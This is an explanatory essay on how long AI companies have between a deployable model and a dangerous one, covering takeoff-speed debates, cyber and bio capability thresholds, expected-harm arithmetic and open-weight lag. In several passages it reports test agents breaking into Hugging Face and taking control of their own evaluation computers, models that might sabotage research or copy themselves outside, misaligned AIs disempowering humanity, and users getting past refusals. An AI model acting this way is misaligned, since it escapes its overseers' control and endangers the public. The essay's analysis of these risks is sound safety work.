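# Measuring the time between a deployable AI model and a dangerous one

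## Slow takeoff and the interval before danger

AI companies release models in sequence, each more capable than the one before. When a company finishes a model good enough to release, it has to ask how long it will be before that model or a successor could do severe harm. That interval is how long the company, its regulators and the public have to notice a danger and act on it.

The interval is the time between the date a model becomes deployable and the date it becomes dangerous. A model is deployable when it is useful and reliable enough that its developer puts it to work, inside the company or for customers. It is dangerous when it could cause or enable severe harm if no effective safeguards were in place. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filters that catch what the training misses, access checks, and security against theft of the model. To test for danger,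 developers and regulators set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which they will treat a model as dangerous. The interval may last years or weeks, or it may be negative, since a model can cross a threshold on the developer's own machines before anyone has decided to release it.

### Slow and fast takeoff

The likely length of the interval depends on the speed of takeoff. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, capability and risk rise through visible intermediate stages. Models that can do a little harm come before models that can do a lot, so people can learn from small accidents. In a fast takeoff, little is visible between the start and the end, and the interval may be over before anyone has measured it.

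"Slow takeoff" can mean very different lengths of time. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on economic growth, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by historical standards, and it could take less than a decade, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

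Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure takeoff by the pace of physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and similar technologies in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of invention arrive almost at once. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also requires automated factories and chip plants, so people outside the AI companies would see physical signs earlier. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match human professionals at all cognitive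 work) quite soon but think it will take very long to transform anything.

### The argument from economic impact

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff starts from the common observation that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will usually build the worse one first. He adds that a somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims hold, AI that could overwhelm human institutions will arrive in a world that lesser AI has already transformed. Christiano has guessed that the lesser AI would arrive years earlier. He grants that nuclear weapons are a large exception.

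The objection Christiano takes most seriously comes from evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet this "slightly worse human" builds no economy. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or run a business, whereas AI companies select their models for usefulness at every step. A weaker AI that engineers have optimised for useful work should therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee.

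The argument makes a prediction that one can check in company accounts. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should be earning trillions of dollars a year, and then tens of trillions, before growth turns explosive. A fast takeoff could begin at almost any smaller figure, even the revenue of a ten-person project. Each tenfold rise in AI revenue therefore rules out a fast takeoff at the levels already passed, and should move an observer towards the slow view. The shift should be small for someone who thinks the AI that finally takes off will work on different principles from today's language models, because the revenue of language models is then weak evidence about takeoff.

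Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, went through Christiano's essay on the subject line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Early on, he objected to the suggestion that the slow view is the one on which AI matters sooner, pointing out that most people who held the slow view still placed the large impact some way off from 2021. Another of his objections matters more for measuring an interval. As Scott Alexander recounts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, progress may look smooth in hindsight, once one knows which quantity to plot, but not to the people living through it. People who are tracking a different quantity would therefore get no warning from the gradual trend.

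World output may well be the wrong curve to watch, because AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives about a 15% chance that AI will have less than $3 trillion a year of economic impact before some AI could disempower humanity. He calls that number especially shaky (Davidson 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*), but his reasons do not depend on its exact value. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, an AI company may prefer to use its best models to improve the next ones rather than to serve customers, and capability may move too fast for the economy to keep up. He also has reasonable grounds for going no higher than 15%. An impact of $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and companies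 train AI to be good at paid work, while he hopes nobody trains it to take over the world.

Something like this may have happened in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The same month, Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A company that gauged danger by revenue would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that used METR's estimate.

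### How a slow takeoff can still be short

Gradual progress can still be fast, because "gradual" means only that there are no jumps. Davidson makes this point about his own model, in which capability rises continuously with computing power and better algorithms. Even if progress never jumps, he thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. His reasons are that AI that can do all the tasks may not be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of them, and that by then AI will be helping to build it.

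Davidson also distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow, from an impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on some part of the world grow. If developers manage to make AI do what they intend, he expects the capabilities takeoff to last about three years and the economic impact takeoff about ten, because ordinary delays, resistance from workers and firms, and caution will slow adoption. The interval before danger depends on the capabilities takeoff, because a malicious user may find a model good enough to misuse while many businesses are still deciding whether to buy it.

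Christiano's own recent statements best illustrate that a slow takeoff need not be long. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), quotes him as admitting that things moved "way faster than I anticipated", and remarks that apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. In other words, the intermediate stages he predicted did arrive, but they have been going by quickly.

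These are one man's estimates, and they are towards the alarming end of the range. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear such outcomes, most think they are a few years away rather than a few months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two well-informed guests estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in an accelerating loop) that produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both agreed that the gap between them was not large, and that a plan is needed at either probability.

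### Three intervals in one example

The question "How long do we have?" has at least three answers, and people who give different ones often don't disagree. Suppose a company has a new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, that finds flaws in source code, and customers use it to repair their own software. To break into a system, an attacker, human or AI, must also pick a flaw that matters, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to get in), get past the defences, reach the valuable machines and stay hidden. The company sets its capability threshold at doing all of this without human help.

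One interval concerns a model that has already been released. Its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, but people develop new tools and methods for using it. One user writes a program that runs the model on the same code a thousand times and keeps only the findings that check out. Another connects it to a tool for testing exploits. A third finds a wording that gets past its refusals. Six months after release, the company's measurements, though accurate at the time, understate what people can do with the same model. As long as the company runs the model on its own servers, it can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw it.

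Another interval spans successive frontier models. For example, a released model might only find software flaws, its successor might write working exploits for some of them, and the model after that might carry out a whole break-in. The interval then lasts from the day the first model became deployable to the day the third crossed the danger threshold, even if the first never hurts anyone. Arguments about takeoff are mostly about this interval. A company can lengthen its own interval by holding back its next model, though its competitors may not do the same.

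Another interval is the time an ability takes to spread from frontier models to everyone. Suppose a company keeps a model that can break into computer networks behind strict safeguards and gives access only to people who defend networks. Sooner or later another developer will publish an open-weight model with the same skill, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can then remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The policy analyst Helen Toner calls the time before that happens an adaptation buffer, and defenders can use it to find and fix security flaws. Theft of the first model would cut this buffer to almost nothing. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading AI companies is too weak, and that if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or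 be stolen.

Suppose clever users push the flaw-finder over the threshold six months after its release, the company's own later model crosses it after eighteen months, and an open-weight model matches that later model after twenty-seven. An executive who says "six months", a forecaster who says "eighteen" and a regulator who says "twenty-seven" are all correct, but they are answering different questions. If they don't notice this, they may well settle on the number they find most comfortable.

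### Why harm can arrive suddenly when capability does not

A break-in takes a series of steps, and completing only some of them gains the attacker little. Suppose there are ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of completing the break-in is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes about one attempt in a thousand. At 80% per step it completes 11% of its attempts, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. As the success rate per step rises steadily, an observer who counts only completed break-ins will see almost nothing for most of the rise.

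The uneven case is worse. If the model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps but always fails the tenth, it completes no break-ins. If a new version then succeeds at the tenth step 90% of the time, an unremarkable gain on one narrow test, the completion rate rises from zero to 82%.

Real attacks don't follow this multiplication exactly. An attacker who can retry a failed step succeeds more often than it implies, and one whose failures set off alarms succeeds less often. More importantly, people can do the steps that the model can't. A skilled criminal who can do the tenth step by hand has a working chain long before the model could complete it alone, so the model becomes dangerous in an expert's hands earlier than in a novice's. This makes harm rise somewhat more gradually, but it also means that a threshold based only on what the model can do unaided will be crossed after the danger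 has begun.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that it mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and had the ambition to take over completely. It is unclear whether those were the only conditions missing or two of many. Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement is about whether a similar incident with more capable models could escalate beyond recovery, and he doubts that many people believe it could.

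Davidson describes another way harm could jump. While people decide where AI is used, their caution and slow procedures limit its effects. If AI systems had goals that conflicted with their developers' and collectively realised that they could disempower humanity, these limits would fail all at once, without a matching jump in ability.

A company wants a leading indicator, which is a measurement that changes before the event it is meant to predict. The rate of completed attacks is a poor one because it stays near zero while success rates on the separate steps climb. Those step success rates are better indicators, and the step at which the model does worst deserves the closest attention.

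## Choosing the dates on which the interval starts and ends

For OpenAI's 2026 models, the interval is either 208 days or minus two days, depending on which events mark its start and end. Both figures use dates that OpenAI published. They differ only because "deployable" and "dangerous" can mean different things, so anyone estimating the next interval has to define those terms first.

### When a model becomes deployable

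The people who build a model usually use it before anyone else does, perhaps to write code, run experiments or test other models. If "deployable" means good enough to put to work, the interval starts on the first day they use it this way, but outsiders often can't find out when that was. OpenAI didn't give this date for GPT-6 Astra in its August and September 2026 announcements about how dangerous the model might be. The company paused some internal activities with Astra on 7 August, for reasons explained in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so its staff were working with the model by then.

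A company may then release a model to selected customers, or release only some of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to offer Astra broadly but give its advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and to more defenders of computer networks later. One model can therefore have several release dates. The general release is the relevant one for a firm that wants help with bookkeeping, but a criminal who has taken over a tester's account can use the cybersecurity abilities from the date of the restricted release.

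The date of general release is the easiest to establish, and it is when most people who might misuse a model get access to it. But the company chooses that date, and if it holds back a finished model for two months, the interval becomes two months shorter even though the model's abilities haven't changed. General release is still a sensible start for questions about public misuse. For questions about theft, or about what a model might do inside the company, first internal use is better, even if one has to guess the date.

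### When a model becomes dangerous

Tests of a dangerous capability are usually easier than the threshold they are meant to detect, so the day a model passes them may be too early an end date for the interval. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, it tested the model on hacking puzzles, on flaws in real web applications and on attacks across simulated networks. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop an attack. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, therefore describes excellent results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for OpenAI's "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

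The precise date on which a model crosses a threshold can mark only a small improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but on two of them it hardly differed from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to rate High. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. On the web applications, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran.

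When tests are inconclusive, a developer may act as soon as it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on this basis, while stating that it had no definitive evidence. A developer normally reaches this point before it can confirm a crossing, and poor tests widen the gap because they rule out very little. The two dates are easy to confuse. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported both OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'".

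One could instead date the danger from when a model's expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, passes a level set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* points out that aviation regulators do something similar when they limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have accident records and know how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the Forum, an industry body, regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise for now. A threshold on training computation would give a more exact date than any of these, because a company can measure the computation it uses. But it would be a worse guide to danger, because better algorithms can now produce a risky model with less computation.

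The last option is to end the interval on the day severe harm occurs. This requires no forecast, but it leaves no time to prevent the harm, and a year without harm may only mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried. Harm can also occur before the other possible end dates. OpenAI acknowledged that its models, one of them unreleased, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, several weeks before it placed any model at its highest cyber level. Whether that break-in was severe enough to end an interval depends on how "severe harm" is defined.

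### How the companies write their thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical, the next level up, if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

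Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave room for judgement even when the evidence is strong, as it was for Astra. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI concluded that these results met the Critical threshold. A stricter reader could accept every result and still question whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems.

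Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level when its help with high-impact attacks causes additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition includes no test score or sum of money, so Google has to judge both what the model can do and how much harm would follow. Anterola, Ball and colleagues observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that a model could therefore be High for OpenAI without yet reaching Google's level.

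Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it significantly helps more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has provisionally treated CB-1 as crossed, as a precaution.

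CB-2 is harder to date because the threshold has already been crossed if read literally, but not if read as Anthropic intended. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model had not crossed CB-2. It also admitted that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" give significant help of the kind described. Anthropic said this reading missed the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the wording.

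Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks that could mark the end of the interval. An earlier version left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing two models that came out in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because there was no threshold to cross.

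Even one company's definitions may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for EU law, notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An interval between High and Critical under the new rules may not be comparable with one under the old ones.

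### Putting the thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues try to make the companies' cyber thresholds comparable by converting them into dollars of expected harm a year. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between N × P × h with AI and without it, added up over ten kinds of attack. This total is then multiplied by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model on the company's servers, 2 if the company publishes the parameters, and almost 0 if only the company uses it.

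One of the ten kinds of attack is ransomware against large firms, in which attackers lock a firm's data and demand payment. The calculation assumes that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year to the 50,000 that would happen without it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion in harm a year if the public could use it. The point of comparison is $1 billion, the damage at which California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts an incident as catastrophic. The comparison is loose because the law covers single incidents, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a great many small crimes.

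Only a few of the inputs come from measurements. One is the 60% success rate, which comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime is another group's estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors say they chose most of the other numbers themselves, including the division of the $500 billion among kinds of attack, the number of extra attacks, most of the success rates and all the release factors. They leave out the help that AI gives defenders. When they estimate the chance of a successful break-in by multiplying the chances of its separate phases, they get about 8% instead of 60%, and they don't resolve the difference.

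The method also can't show when AI crossed $1 billion of added harm. Only two of the ten kinds of attack depend on the simulated attack test, and the other eight, including phishing and fraud, stay at the values chosen for Mythos Preview. The calculation therefore gives $49.9 billion even for a model that fails every attempt at the test, so it would put a much weaker model far above $1 billion too. The method is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. On the central estimates, Mythos Preview is far above $1 billion with public access and below it with access only for vetted customers, although the second result depends heavily on release factors that nobody has measured.

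Anterola and colleagues also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computation. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run isn't enough, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that condition. The amount of computation also affects the result, because success rates keep rising as testers let a model work for longer. Under this rule, models first crossed the threshold in April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed the attack six times and GPT-5.5 completed it twice. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had already treated as High in February, never completed it.

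The same approach produces no threshold for biological weapons, because there is almost no record of sophisticated attacks and no independently validated test covers every step from the idea to the release of a weapon. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of harm. They set it at five times the old trend for at least three months. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's best model improved by 16 points in the 134 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 2.7 times the old trend. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 60 days later, the result would have been about 1.8 times the old trend. Partly because a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold, Anterola and colleagues would rather use the dates on which models become available inside a company, but companies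 don't always publish those dates.

### One case, several intervals

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). The intervals below run from different releases to different end dates.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex as High (5 February) | OpenAI names Astra Critical (1 September) | 208 |
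| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex as High (5 February) | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical (7 August) | 183 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking (5 March) | OpenAI names Astra Critical (1 September) | 180 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 (23 April) | OpenAI names Astra Critical (1 September) | 131 |
| OpenAI releases Astra (3 September) | OpenAI names Astra Critical (1 September) | −2 |
| OpenAI releases Astra (3 September) | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical (7 August) | −27 |

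The 208 days run from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have reached OpenAI's lower threshold, High, to the day the company concluded that a later model, Astra, had reached the higher one. They don't measure the time from a harmless model to a dangerous one, because High is already a level of danger. If the interval ended when a model reached High, it would be zero days for GPT-5.3-Codex. The interval also doesn't show when Astra gained its abilities, which must have been before OpenAI finished weighing the evidence.

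The 208-day interval also uses two different standards of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule High out, but it classified Astra as Critical because it believed Astra met the threshold. If both dates use the "cannot rule out" standard, the interval is 183 days. The interval could also start with the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would make it 180 days. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model to have safeguards for High cyber capability.

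Labeling a model High as a precaution makes the interval start earlier and lengthens it, while labeling a model Critical as a precaution makes it end earlier and shortens it. The interval is 131 days if it starts with GPT-5.5, the first OpenAI model that testers saw complete the simulated attack, instead of with the February label. A company that was quick to declare High and slow to declare Critical would report a comfortably long interval, whatever its models could do.

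The label's date also doesn't determine when particular protections had to begin. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February that GPT-5.3-Codex's High label required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had failed to apply. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

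Astra's own interval is negative because OpenAI finished its assessment before the release, which is the right order. The length of the interval means little, since it would have been zero if OpenAI had announced its finding on launch day. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say when the broad release would come, so nobody outside the company could have calculated the interval on 1 September. The minus sign is more informative, because it means the public never had a version of Astra that was still below the Critical threshold. Nobody could therefore have used experience with the released model to prepare for the point at which it became dangerous. A negative interval does not mean that customers received an unprotected cyberweapon. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden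 cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives a reason to expect a negative interval. Many safety policies at the time centred on tests before public release. METR thought this sensible for cars or toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its parameters, or employees could misuse it in secret. Even during training, the model itself could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where people require strict security long before anyone has a product to sell.

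Companies have accepted part of this. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework covers misaligned behaviour during internal deployment, which an outside critic welcomed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, while finding the proposed safeguards inadequate. In August 2026, OpenAI described work to strengthen its safeguards "across all stages of the training process" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and for Astra it added an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. In Google DeepMind's framework, the timing of the safety review depends on the danger. If a model could greatly accelerate AI research, Google requires a review before large-scale internal use as well as before release. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, it requires the review only before release, although it also protects the parameters against theft.

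METR's argument also points to a gap in the expected-harm calculation. Anterola and colleagues set the harm from a model that only its developer uses at almost zero. They allow for theft and insider misuse, but because they are estimating misuse, they leave out a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The near-zero figure could badly mislead a company deciding whether to keep training a model.

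METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can keep criminals from using a company's model for cyberattacks and can prevent knowledge of how to make terrible weapons from spreading widely. A company can reverse a release more easily than training. If it withdraws a model, customers can no longer misuse it, but thieves can still steal the parameters for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore asks companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before their employees start using a model widely. A company that did this and published the date would also give outsiders the start date that is missing for Astra.

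## Measuring past intervals from how fast other models catch up

Outsiders seldom learn when a company first used a model internally, but they do know when it released the model and how the model scored on tests. That is enough to measure one kind of past interval, the time an ability takes to spread from frontier models to open-weight ones. One takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its developer) that scored at least as well, and subtracts the release dates. A programmer writing as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts it as a formula:

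lag = D − T

Here D is the release date of the open-weight model, and T is the date a closed model first reached its score.

### A worked case

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested it on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, 131 days before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI rounds this gap to four months.

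Deciding that two scores match takes some judgement. Only eight of the 70 were expert-grade tasks, so GLM-5.2 could be somewhat weaker than Opus 4.6 at the hardest work and still look equal.

A lag of four months doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in four months. On the general index of AI ability that yaroslavvb uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, and the calculation doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach that score. AISI likewise doesn't treat the four months as a prediction of when open-weight models will repeat the April gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen.

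The method also gives the shortest wait. Suppose a new open-weight model raises the best open score from 40 to 51. Closed models must have passed 41 and 45 no later than they passed 51, so the wait for an open-weight model at those lower scores was at least as long. Defenders may therefore have had longer than the headline figure to prepare for the lesser abilities.

An open-weight model's lag behind the frontier can also be measured after its release, and the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, meaning that only closed models had matched its score during those 64 days. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the best ability that anyone could download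 was 93 days old.

### Why an ability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

The lag at release is an estimate of the adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why she expects such buffers to end. A government can pursue policies about the frontier, wherever it is, by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

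Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to cheaper computation and to algorithms that need less of it. They cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for image classification every nine months. If both rates hold, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every six and a half months and falls to a tenth in about 22 months. The cost of language models has fallen at a similar rate in at least one case. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

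As costs fall, people with small budgets can afford abilities that only large companies could before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Large companies also get more ability for the same money, which is the performance effect. A fixed ability can therefore spread to everyone while the leaders stay ahead, and the lag can stay at a few months year after year. Tasks with a performance ceiling are the exception, because others catch up once the leaders can hardly improve. A test that the best models have nearly mastered will thus make the lag look shorter than it is on harder work.

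Falling costs alone probably don't explain a lag as short as four months. At the rates above, training costs fall by only about a third in that time, so the open developer would still need roughly two-thirds of the frontier company's original budget. But the model of Pilz and colleagues assumes that each developer can use only the models it has trained itself. In practice, a developer can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. US security agencies have alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown". Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else has to pay only to run it.

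Some dangerous abilities may have no buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. A small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool with that little computation, so there would be no period when only large companies had it.

Defenders also lose part of the buffer if nobody notices the ability when it first appears, which can happen when a developer tests its model poorly. A good forecast gives them more time, because they can begin preparing before any model has the ability. Toner thought people could already begin preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that this ability was close. She favours delaying open releases for a limited time, but doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough.

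### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2's lag depends on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees with AISI that the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. But CAISI found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. AISI also found a longer lag on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

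| What GLM-5.2 did | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The two measures of general ability are nearly as far apart as the extremes, so the results don't show that open-weight models are simply further behind on hacking. AISI gives the network attack less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep to a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

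AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier overall, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range leaves out a worse result for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model AISI tested. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was at least seven months.

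Other estimates are mostly near the lower end of AISI's range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. These estimates cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

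Mozilla also calculates that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, while the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about a year. That would be surprising, and it is a reason not to treat 4.4 months as a constant.

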